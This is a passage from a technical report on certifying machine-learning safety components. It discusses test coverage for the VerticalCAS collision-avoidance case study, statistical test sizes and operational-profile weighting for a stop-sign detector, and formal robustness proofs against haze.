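The fullest attempt so far to count every cell is a 2026 study at the German Aerospace Center by Stefani and colleagues, who set out to meet EASA's demand for completeness. They applied their method to VerticalCAS, one of a group of research systems based on ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the decision logic of ACAS X as a large numeric table, which neural networks can replace.

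The method has five steps:

1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, into one.
2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether each dependency follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Use these dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. Divide each parameter into intervals, or bins, with finer bins where safety depends more on the exact value.
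5. Count which cells contain at least one data point, and turn the empty cells into new test scenarios.

Engineers then run the new scenarios, add the results to the data and repeat the count until

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}|} = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the set of cells left after the reductions. Unlike the rule about pairs, this requires a data point in every remaining cell. It works only for parameters that have a natural order, so a dimension such as the kind of object covering a sign would need separate treatment.

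VerticalCAS has just five parameters, so Stefani and colleagues skipped the grouping. They also used bins of equal size throughout.

| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
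| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins makes 55,296,000 cells. Reducing two parameters to one bin each leaves 192,000.

Two further exclusions come from the physics of the encounter. In the simulations the intruder flew level, so only the system's own aircraft could close the vertical gap, at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. The study counts a vertical separation below 100 feet as a conflict. With $\tau$ seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only from a relative altitude of up to

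$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\ 100 + 53.3\,\tau)\ \text{feet}.$$

At ten seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds on it includes the whole range. The other exclusion covers aircraft that are already moving apart vertically, such as when the system's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. Together the two exclusions remove 60.2% of the 192,000 cells, leaving 76,416.

Stefani and colleagues then counted how many cells their earlier simulations had filled. The 1.97 million rows of data filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the exclusions, the data filled 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the exclusions removed 69% of the filled cells but only 60% of all cells. Even so, the number of cells still to test fell from 185,545 to 74,415. The simulations were not designed for coverage, and the method's main output is a list of the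 cells they left empty.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, reports much higher coverage for the same kind of data when each parameter is counted alone. It divided each parameter into 100 bins. The 1.97 million rows filled all the bins for time, about 90% for relative altitude and about 64% for the aircraft's own vertical rate. The ranges differ from those in the first study, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between 64% and 3% is far too large for the different ranges to explain. Even the 90% overstates how well the data cover relative altitude, because most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, in a range that extended to 2,800 feet on either side.

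### Whether the reductions lost anything important

Stefani and colleagues say that the method preserves all safety-relevant combinations. They remove a cell only if it is "provably infeasible or non-critical" and keep it if they are unsure. The rule is sensible, but it applies to the last cut, from 192,000 cells to 76,416. The much larger cut before it, from 55,296,000 to 192,000, came from reducing the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate to one bin each.

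They merged the previous advisories because this parameter keeps the advice consistent over time and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. But according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the system consists of nine separate neural networks, one for each previous advisory, so a data point in a merged cell may have tested only one of them. Counting the networks separately would take nine times as many cells, or 687,744.

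An unsafe response reported in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) is also direct evidence that the previous advisory matters to safety. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, the next advisory from a network for vertical collision avoidance was to reverse and descend at that rate. A test of the same positions and speeds after a different advisory would have used a different network and could have missed the fault. The previous advisory also affects how the aircraft moves. In the motion model in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), the aircraft briefly keeps following the previous advisory after a new one, because pilots take time to respond.

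The intruder's vertical rate was reduced to one bin because every simulated intruder flew level, but the operating conditions in the study's own table include intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute. The altitude limit is well supported only for level intruders. If the intruder can also move vertically, the gap can close twice as fast. With ten seconds left, a conflict is then possible from 1,167 feet instead of 633, so the limit excludes cells that could end in a collision. Stefani and colleagues point out that the limit would have to use both aircraft's vertical rates in that case.

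Excluding aircraft that are moving apart has a different weakness, because it assumes that the network gives reasonable advice. For example, an aircraft might be 400 feet below a level intruder and descending slowly, 20 seconds before they meet. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft can gain nearly 500 feet in that time and arrive close to the intruder's altitude. Such a cell is harmless only if the network makes no mistake in it, and the purpose of the tests is to find such mistakes.

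| Reduction | Cells left | Reason in the study | What the reason leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous advisory, 9 bins to 1 | 6,144,000 | It does not describe positions | Each value has its own network |
| Intruder's vertical rate, 32 bins to 1 | 192,000 | Simulated intruders flew level | Intruders that climb or descend |
| Altitude limit | About 152,800 | The gap cannot close in time | It can if the intruder also moves |
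| Aircraft moving apart | 76,416 | Separation is growing | A wrong advisory can reverse this |

The study's claim is therefore too strong for VerticalCAS. At most, the 76,416 cells contain the critical positions and speeds for a level intruder, provided the network does not steer aircraft back into conflict. The simulations filled at most about 0.1% of the original 55,296,000 cells, even if each of the 6,455 filled cells had data for all nine advisories. Stefani and colleagues present the case study as a proof of concept and say its exact numbers are not the point. Their method is still useful because someone who disagrees with an exclusion can restore the cells and recount. An applicant who used it for certification should report coverage before and after every reduction, with the evidence for that reduction.

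### Measures without cells

Counting cells requires choosing the boundaries between conditions. For continuous parameters such as rainfall and visibility, researchers have also tried to measure coverage geometrically. They treat each test as a point in a space with one axis per parameter and measure the share of that space the points cover. Hirschle and colleagues compared several such measures in 2024, and Stefani and colleagues summarise the results.

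One measure of coverage is the volume of the test points' convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains them) divided by the volume of the ODD. The hull has a clear boundary, but its volume does not depend on how the points inside it are spread. With two parameters, four tests at the corners of the range would give 100% coverage even with the middle untested. Hulls are also hard to compute with many parameters.

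Another approach is to draw a sphere of radius $r$ around each test and count the space inside the spheres as covered. The result depends strongly on the radius. In six dimensions, a sphere has a volume of about $5.17\,r^6$, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 64. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, the spheres around 10,000 tests have a total volume of about 5% of the space for $r = 0.1$, and about 330% for $r = 0.2$. The total can exceed 100% because spheres overlap and extend beyond the edges of the ODD. A team could correct for both, but it would still have to explain why a test at one rainfall rate is evidence about performance at rates a tenth or a fifth of the range away.

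A kernel density estimate replaces the hard edge of the sphere with a smooth bump around each test. For $n$ tests $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the density at a condition $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_b(x - x_i),$$

where $K_b$ is the bump and $b$ its width. Regions with a low density have few tests nearby. Hirschle and colleagues favour this approach, because it copes better with many parameters and shows where the gaps are. The team still has to choose the width and decide how low a density counts as a gap. The factor $1/n$ can also mislead. If the team adds 9,000 clear-weather images to a set of 1,000, the estimated density in fog drops to about a tenth, although the set contains as many foggy images as before. Leaving out the factor avoids this.

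| Measure | What someone has to choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | The limits between conditions | The number of cells grows very fast |
| Convex hull | Nothing beyond the axes | Ignores gaps inside the hull |
| Spheres around tests | The radius | The result can be almost any figure |
| Density estimate | The width and a threshold | Can smooth over small gaps |

Cells are the best basis for the stop-sign detector's safety case. A reviewer can understand an empty cell such as "high fog, dark, severe damage" and ask for images of it, whereas a density of 0.03 needs interpretation. Density estimates are more useful for finding gaps within a cell. If all the images in the high-fog cell have visibility near the cell's upper limit, a density estimate will show this clustering, which a count of cells would miss.

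### What a covered cell establishes

Coverage describes the test set, and its formulas do not include the model. Two detectors tested on the same images therefore have the same coverage, even if one finds every sign and the other finds none. A cell counts as covered even when the detector fails on every image in it.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety and compare it with Jeffrey Voas's model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first requirement. An image of a damaged sign in fog may exercise a weakness in the detector without revealing it, for example if the detector's box around the sign shifts but still overlaps the correct box by more than the required minimum.

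Even a correct result in a cell applies only to the images the team used. Julian and Kochenderfer similarly point out that simulations can only ever cover a finite number of encounters, so they cannot guarantee that a network is right in every situation.

In the AMLAS argument, coverage therefore supports G5.9, the claim that the test data are sufficient, but not G5.5, the claim that the results meet the requirement. A table that only ticks the covered cells should not be presented as evidence that the detector works in those conditions. It becomes evidence about the detector only if it gives the number of images and misses for each covered cell.

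## How many tests each condition needs

A covered cell may contain one image or a thousand. If the detector finds the sign in all ten images of a foggy cell, its true success rate there could still be 80%, because a detector with that rate finds all ten signs about one time in nine. The verification team therefore needs to know how many tests it needs to support a claim. The calculations below use the 95% target from SR1 and treat each test as an independent trial that the detector passes or fails.

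### What a run of passes supports

A detector with a true success rate $s$ passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $s^n$. To claim a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the team needs enough tests that a detector at exactly 95% would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

The claim therefore requires 59 tests without a failure. The 95% confidence means that a detector at or below the limit would pass this check at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular detector is above the limit.

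For stricter requirements, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the permitted failure rate. Wiesbrock mentions a system that should detect people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. Supporting that figure would require about three million independent tests, each with a person on the track, with no misses.

When some tests fail, the size of the test set matters as much as the score. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025), gives the example of a classifier that must exceed 90% accuracy. If it gets 94 of 100 test cases right, the evidence is too weak, because a classifier with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least as well 11.7% of the time. If it gets 188 of 200 right, also 94%, that probability falls to 3.2%, and the claim passes at the usual 5% significance level. The classifier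 that scored 94 out of 100 may still be adequate, but the team has not yet shown that it is.

MLR1 and MLR2 use mean average precision, which is not a share of passed tests, so these formulas do not apply to it. For scores whose distribution is unknown, Schweighofer and colleagues list alternatives such as the bootstrap. To use the bootstrap, a team draws many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and calculates the score for each. The value that 95% of these scores exceed is an approximate lower bound.

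Ignoring this uncertainty can make later calculations wrong. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes 500 simulated drives that produced 181,000 data points on how often an object detector succeeds at each distance. The researchers used these rates to predict the probability that an automatic braking system would stay safe. A method without confidence intervals missed the true probability for every way of grouping the distances. The researchers' own method uses confidence intervals and then widens the range of probabilities further, and its predictions were consistent with the true probability every time.

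### Plans that allow some failures

The 59-test check often fails good detectors. A detector with a true success rate of 99% passes all 59 tests with probability $0.99^{59} \approx 0.55$, so it would fail the check in about 45% of cells, or about 770 of the 1,728. The developers would then spend time investigating hundreds of problems that do not exist.

A longer test can allow a few misses and still give the same protection. With $c$ permitted misses, the team needs an $n$ for which

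$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{\,n-k} \le 0.05.$$

| Misses allowed | Tests per cell | Tests for 1,728 cells | Cells that a 99% detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 101,952 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 160,704 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 214,272 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 264,384 | 7% |
| 5 | 208 | 359,424 | 2% |

The team has to choose the plan before testing. If it decides to extend the run to 93 tests only after seeing one miss in the first 59, the probability that a detector at the 95% limit passes rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

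Published test plans also need checking against the requirement. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives a plan for a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point. The plan requires 9,326 tests and allows 513 failures. That limit is 5.5% of the tests, so a detector with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the plan could allow only about 431 failures in the same number of tests.

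### Claims about many conditions at once

If the detector's true rate were just below 95% in every cell, it would still pass the 59-test check by luck in about 84 of the 1,728 cells. The Bonferroni correction, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe, limits the chance of any false claim to 5% by dividing that risk by the number of claims. Each cell then needs 204 tests without a failure, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n \le 0.05/1728$, or about 352,500 tests in total. But a detector with a true rate of 99% would fail this stricter check in about 87% of cells.

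The team doesn't need the correction if it makes a single claim, that every cell meets 95%, and withdraws it if any cell fails. If that claim is false, at least one cell is below 95%, and that cell has at most a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests. But almost no detector could pass every test in every cell. To have an even chance of passing all 101,952, it would have to miss fewer than seven signs in a million. In practice some cells will fail, and the team will want to exclude them from the ODD and keep the rest. It is then making a separate claim about each remaining cell, so it needs the correction.

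Claims about combinations of fewer conditions need far fewer images, because each image covers 15 pairs of conditions. The minimums below assume a perfectly balanced test set and no misses.

| Claim about every | Claims | Images without correction | Images with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single condition | 21 | 236 | 472 |
| Pair of conditions | 183 | 944 | 2,560 |
| Three conditions | 847 | 3,776 | 12,160 |
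| Cell | 1,728 | 101,952 | 352,512 |

Most teams can obtain a few thousand images, so claims about pairs are realistic, but they are weaker than claims about single cells. The pair "high fog, dark" includes 144 cells. If the tests were spread evenly across them and the detector failed every test in one cell, the pair's success rate would drop by only 0.7 percentage points.

### Counting approaches instead of frames

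Successive video frames are not independent tests. At 30 frames a second, 59 frames show two seconds of one approach to one sign, in the same light and behind the same branch. If an approach contributes $m$ frames, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within an approach, $N$ frames are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A hundred approaches of 180 frames make 18,000 frames, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 200.

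Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. A system can enter a region of difficult inputs and stay there, its surroundings can become steadily harder, or a first failure can corrupt its internal state. They use a model by Klotz in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous test failed. Under this model, if the detector misses 5% of frames and each miss has a 95% chance of being followed by another, it misses the sign for 20 frames at a time on average. It would then pass a check of 59 consecutive frames about 82% of the time, compared with 5% if misses were independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao warn that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations can make a claim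 dangerously optimistic.

Counting whole recordings is safer. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq et al. (2026) calculate performance for each recording in their main comparisons and use frames only to describe how a model's confidence relates to its errors. For the stop-sign detector, the natural unit is one approach to one sign. The 59 approaches should include different signs and drives, since 59 passes by the same sign on one foggy morning provide little more evidence than one pass.

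If a pass means that the detector found the sign in time for the car to stop, 59 passes support a claim about approaches, not about 95% of frames. To test SR1 as written, the team can calculate the share of frames with a detection in each approach and then bootstrap whole approaches.

### Wiesbrock's case for representative tests

Wiesbrock considers the environment as a whole rather than each condition on its own. He argues that test cases must appear in the same proportions as in real use, because a promise of 90% accuracy refers to the inputs the system will receive in use. The operational profile describes these proportions by giving the probabilities with which conditions and combinations occur. He says results from combinatorial test sets are not valid without this information.

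His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A customer in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, has been guaranteed 90% accuracy and hires two testers.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would accept the classifier and the other would reject it, even though both measured correctly. Real models show the same effect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

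To obtain the right mix, Wiesbrock proposes probabilistically extended ontologies, or PEONs. The ontology divides the ODD into classes by listing what can occur in it, with attributes and relations. The extension gives each class a probability. Entering thousands of probabilities by hand is impractical, so an engineer specifies only how often each attribute takes each value and how the attributes depend on one another. For example, snow falls only when it is cold, and temperature depends on the season and the time of day. An algorithm then calculates probabilities for the combinations. Software draws test cases from this distribution, picks exact values within each range, and passes them to a simulator.

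His stopping rule says when the team has run enough of these tests. If $p_0$ is the permitted failure rate and the team expects a true rate $p$ of about half that, the number of tests $n$ has to satisfy

$$\sqrt{n} \ge \frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma(p) + z_\beta\,\sigma(p_0)}{p_0 - p}, \qquad \sigma(q) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the permitted risks of the two possible errors, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail test, and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution (1.645 for a risk of 5%). A limit of 5% with both risks at 5% requires 606 tests. A simpler method is to set a margin $d$, run enough tests to estimate the failure rate to within $d$, and accept the system if the estimate is below $p_0 - d$. With a margin of one percentage point and an estimate of 2.5%, this takes about 960 tests.

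The two risks are easy to confuse because sources label them differently. In Wiesbrock's formula, $\alpha$ is the risk of rejecting a good system and $\beta$ is the risk of accepting a bad one, but Schweighofer and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the risk of accepting a bad one. A team that put the customary values of 0.05 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$ into Wiesbrock's formula would run only 311 tests and would accept a detector at the limit one time in five.

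Wiesbrock bases his objection to combinatorial tests partly on two experiments he ran with Großmann. In the first, they selected test images for an object detector so that every combination of two, three or four attributes appeared. The more attributes they combined, the less the test images resembled the training data, and they concluded that such tests never reproduce the quality figures a developer gives. In the second, they tested a model for recognising attributes of pedestrians that had a stated accuracy of about 95.5%. A uniform selection of test images gave a clearly different figure. Selections that matched the frequency of each attribute came closer, and modelling the dependencies between attributes brought the figure closer still.

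Both experiments show that the mix of images changes the average. But the second used test images from the training data and used the developer's figure as the correct value, so agreement with that figure does not show how accurate the model would be on a street.

### The case for rare and dangerous conditions

An accurate average can hide a serious problem in a rare condition. A condition with 1% of the samples and a 40% failure rate adds only 0.4 points to the overall failure rate. If the detector misses 2% of signs in all other conditions, its overall success rate is 97.6%, still above 95%.

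Representative tests are also a slow way to find such problems. If a damaged sign in heavy fog appears in one approach in 100,000, collecting 59 examples by ordinary driving would take about 5.9 million approaches. Risk also depends on harm as well as frequency, and a rare miss can cause more harm than a common one. On a clear day, drivers on the main road may see a car that has missed a stop sign and brake in time, but in heavy fog they may not. This is a good reason to over-represent hard cases in the verification data, as Paterson and colleagues advise.

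Wiesbrock accepts part of this argument. He describes a system that misses light-skinned people on the tracks with probability $10^{-10}$ and dark-skinned people with probability $2 \times 10^{-8}$. If both groups are equally common, the average is about $10^{-8}$, the permitted rate. He considers this unacceptable and requires the system to meet the limit for each group. He would draw a separate representative sample from each. The same reasoning applies to someone who drives through a foggy valley every morning.

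His objection to combinatorial tests is therefore too broad. The mix of dogs and cats changes the overall accuracy but not the 95% for cats or the 85% for dogs, and both testers could have reported those two figures correctly. An unrepresentative test set can give valid results for each condition if it has enough images of that condition and they are typical of it. A pairwise set with one image per pair has far too few.

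### Weighting the results by the operational profile

A team can test rare conditions heavily and still estimate performance on the road, by weighting the result for each condition by how often it occurs. With $w_i$ as the share of condition $i$ in the operational profile and $r_i$ as its measured failure rate over $n_i$ tests, the overall failure rate and its standard error are

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{r_i(1-r_i)}{n_i}}.$$

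| Condition | Share on the road | Tests | Misses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Light fog | 5% | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Heavy fog | 1% | 300 | 120 | 40% |

The detector misses 14.3% of the signs in this test set, but the weighted failure rate is 2.5%. This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 representative tests. Its standard error is 0.66 percentage points, about what 560 representative tests would give, because only 400 of the 1,000 tests were in clear weather. However, the team learns that the detector fails in heavy fog, which 1,000 representative tests would have included only about ten times. Wiesbrock also recommends reweighting existing results, and warns that the significance levels then have to be recalculated.

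If the team cares only about the overall figure, Neyman allocation is the most efficient way to divide the tests. It gives each condition tests in proportion to $w_i\sqrt{r_i(1-r_i)}$. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend it, although the formula they print lacks the square root. Here Neyman allocation would give heavy fog only 33 of 1,000 tests. For a safety case, it is better to set a minimum for every condition first and use Neyman allocation for the rest.

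The weighted figure is only as accurate as the profile. In this example, the detector exceeds a 5% failure rate when heavy fog makes up more than 7.5% of approaches, assuming the extra fog replaces clear weather. A team should report such a limit so that readers can compare it with local weather records. If the car moves to a foggier region, the team would need the failure rate for each condition to calculate a new average.

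The weights also have to reflect how often conditions occur together. If 10% of approaches are in fog and the detector fails 40% of the time in dark fog, that combination adds between 0 and 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate, depending on how many of the foggy approaches are in the dark. PEONs can model these dependencies, but only if someone knows them. In his railway example, Wiesbrock assigned uniform probabilities to the movements of cars and did not account for drivers slowing down near a crossing.

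A short record of real use also leaves the profile uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of language-model agents, deals with this by calculating a range for each share instead of a single value. If $m_k$ of $M$ recorded cases belong to condition $k$, its share lies between

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s},$$

where $s$ is a small number that sets the weight of prior belief, often 1 or 2. With $s=2$ and one case of heavy fog in 200 recorded approaches, the range is 0.5% to 1.5%. If the record contained no heavy fog at all, the share could still be as high as 1%.

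A cell with no test data has no failure rate to weight, so Wiesbrock's method requires data for every class that occurs with more than negligible probability. Where data are missing, the team can assume that the detector always fails. If the empty cells make up 2% of approaches, this assumption adds two percentage points to the overall failure rate. That increase may be tolerable, but the team still has no evidence of how the detector performs in those cells.

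### Reading results from a hard test set

Weighting corrects the balance between conditions, but not the selection of images within a condition. Suppose the team examines 10,000 images of fog, picks the 300 on which an earlier model failed, and finds that the new detector fails on 90 of them, or 30%. If the detector succeeds on the other 9,700 images, its failure rate in fog is only 0.9%. The team couldn't calculate that rate from the 300 images alone, even with weather statistics.

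To estimate the failure rate in fog, the team also has to test a random sample of the images it did not pick. If the detector fails on 5 out of 500 of these (1%), the estimated failure rate in fog is $0.03 \times 30\% + 0.97 \times 1\%$, or about 1.9%. This works because the team knows how it chose each image. If it searched until it found enough failures and kept no record of the images it passed over, nobody can estimate the rate from those tests.

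*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will occur. The verification data should support both, with a random sample within every condition to estimate failure rates and a separate set of hard cases to show how the detector fails. For the hard cases, the team should report the number of failures and what they have in common, not a percentage that readers could mistake for performance on the road.

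### Bayesian estimates of reliability

A safety engineer usually wants to know the probability that the detector meets its requirement. Calculating it requires a prior, which states the assessor's belief before the tests, and Bayes' theorem to update that belief. The usual difficulty is justifying a complete prior distribution. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with those statements, and takes the most pessimistic result.

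For example, an assessor might be able to justify a confidence $\theta$ that the detector's failure rate is at most 1%. After $n$ independent passes with no failures, the lowest confidence that the rate is within the 5% limit is

$$\frac{\theta\,(0.99)^n}{\theta\,(0.99)^n + (1-\theta)(0.95)^n}.$$

This worst case puts all the favourable belief at exactly 1% and the rest just above 5%. Reaching 95% confidence takes 125 passes from a starting confidence of 10%, 72 from 50%, and 19 from 90%. Earlier evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the assessor can defend the starting figure. Results from the developers' internal tests might help support that figure, but the team must not count the same images again as new evidence.

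Salako and Zhao find that when tests may be correlated, a long run of successes eventually reduces confidence in the system unless the assessor had a certain level of confidence before testing started. In some scenarios, a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. A likely explanation is that a perfect run also fits a system whose failures come in long clusters that the tests have not yet reached, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

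Dong and colleagues use the operational profile to estimate how likely a classifier is to mislabel a random input in use. They divide the inputs into regions so small that every input in a region should have the same correct label. For each region, they estimate the share of inputs that the model gets wrong and the probability that an input in use falls in that region. They multiply the two and add up the products to get the overall probability of misclassification. An earlier version of the model, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), gives upper bounds on that probability with stated confidence levels. The stop-sign detector's team would have to adapt the method, because the detector must also locate each sign. They would also need a profile over the images themselves, which is much harder to obtain than the frequency of fog.

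### Borrowing evidence from related cells

With 1,728 cells and perhaps 10,000 images, many cells will contain only a few images or none. In *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant models in each situation, the estimate for a cell with little evidence depends mostly on the prior. The paper suggests hierarchical or factored models as a remedy but does not test them.

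A hierarchical model assumes that related cells have similar failure rates and estimates from the data how much those rates vary. Each cell's estimate combines its own results with those of the group. Suppose foggy cells typically fail on 4% of images, and the group's results are given the weight of 50 images, equivalent to two misses in 50. A cell with five images and no misses gets an estimate of $2/55$, or 3.6%, which is more sensible than the zero its own results would give.

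A factored model instead gives each condition its own effect on the failure rate. For the detector's six dimensions, the team then has to estimate 16 numbers rather than 1,728. Adding an effect for every pair of conditions raises the 16 to 109. The team can estimate either set from a few thousand images, and the model also predicts a failure rate for every empty cell.

Both kinds of model can hide the cells that matter most. If the detector misses two signs out of five in one foggy cell, the hierarchical estimate is $4/55$, or 7.3%, although the true rate may well be 40%. A factored model with pairwise effects cannot represent a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. The team can use such models to decide where to test next. It can also use them to support claims about cells with few images, if the model has correctly predicted results for other cells that the team left out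 when fitting it. But when a cell's results are much worse than the model predicts, the team should collect more images of that cell rather than report the model's lower estimate.

Pooling over time carries a similar risk. CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight, so its estimate can stay high after the detector gets worse, for instance because the camera lens has aged.

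## Formal proofs and neuron coverage as evidence

The stop-sign detector could still fail on a foggy image that lies between two it handled correctly, however many the verification team tests. A mathematical proof can rule out failures across a whole range of inputs. Neuron coverage measures how much of the network the tests have activated. Proofs about images usually concern pixel values, and neuron coverage concerns the network's internal signals, so the team has to work out what each shows about the detector's behavior in rain, fog or glare.

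Paterson and colleagues suggest formal proof as additional evidence in stage 5 because tests are unlikely to cover everything. They do not mention neuron coverage in their account of that stage.

### Local robustness and how to prove it

Most proofs about image models concern local robustness, the property that the output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given sample. Suppose a classifier gives each possible label $k$ a score $f_k(x)$, and the sample image $x$ has the correct label $y$. The classifier is locally robust at $x$ if

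$$f_y(x') > f_k(x') \quad \text{for all } k \ne y \text{ and all } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed in any pixel. An $\epsilon$ of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can independently stay the same or move one step up or down, there are already $3^{3072}$ possible images, too many to test.

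A verifier is a program that searches this range for a counterexample, an image for which some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If it finds one, it returns the image, and anyone can check it by running the network. If it shows that no such image exists, the property holds. If it runs out of time, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

To show that no violation exists, verifiers calculate limits on the network's outputs. Suppose a toy network has a single input $x$ between −1 and 1, and the correct label wins as long as the margin

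$$m = 1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

is positive. Each $\max(0,\cdot)$ term is a neuron of the common ReLU type, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a simple verifier concludes that the margin lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This is not yet a proof, because the lower limit is negative. But the calculation assumed that both neurons could reach 1 together, which is impossible. The verifier therefore splits the range at zero. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same result, so the property holds everywhere.

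This method, branch and bound, can require a huge number of splits. A network with 300 neurons that might each be on or off has up to $2^{300}$ cases. Better verifiers calculate tighter limits to avoid most of the splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-performing tools combine branch and bound with linear limits calculated on graphics processors.

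### Why pixel limits reveal little about fog

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that local robustness can lose its real-world meaning. Fog is a good example. In a simple model, haze of strength $\epsilon$ mixes every pixel with the colour of the fog, $C$:

$$x'_i = (1-\epsilon)\,x_i + \epsilon\, C.$$

White haze of strength 0.5 changes a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.55. A proof that allows pixel changes of up to 0.01 covers haze on that pixel only up to a strength of about 0.011, which is too faint to notice.

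Raising the pixel limit enough to include fog does not solve the problem, because no network could then satisfy it. With a limit of 0.5, any image can turn into the same uniform grey, so the ranges around a stop sign and a speed-limit sign both contain that grey image, and no classifier could label it correctly for both.

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared robustness to pixel changes with robustness to haze. They trained classifiers on small images of German speed-limit signs and used a verifier to find the smallest pixel change and the smallest haze strength that produced a wrong label. They published these results for six of the images and two simple models.

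| Image | Pixel change, model 1A | Pixel change, model 1B | Haze, model 1A | Haze, model 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

The pixel measure favours the model that withstands less haze for images 4 and 52 and gives a tie for the rest. The paper's text and table give opposite results for image 52. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the measures disagree, but they do show that one measure cannot substitute for the other.

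### How DeepCert proves robustness to haze

DeepCert replaces the pixel limit with the haze formula. The user chooses a fog colour and a maximum haze strength $p$, and the verifier Marabou searches for a strength between 0 and $p$ at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If there is none, the label stays correct at every strength up to $p$. Only the haze strength varies freely, whereas a pixel limit lets thousands of values vary independently.

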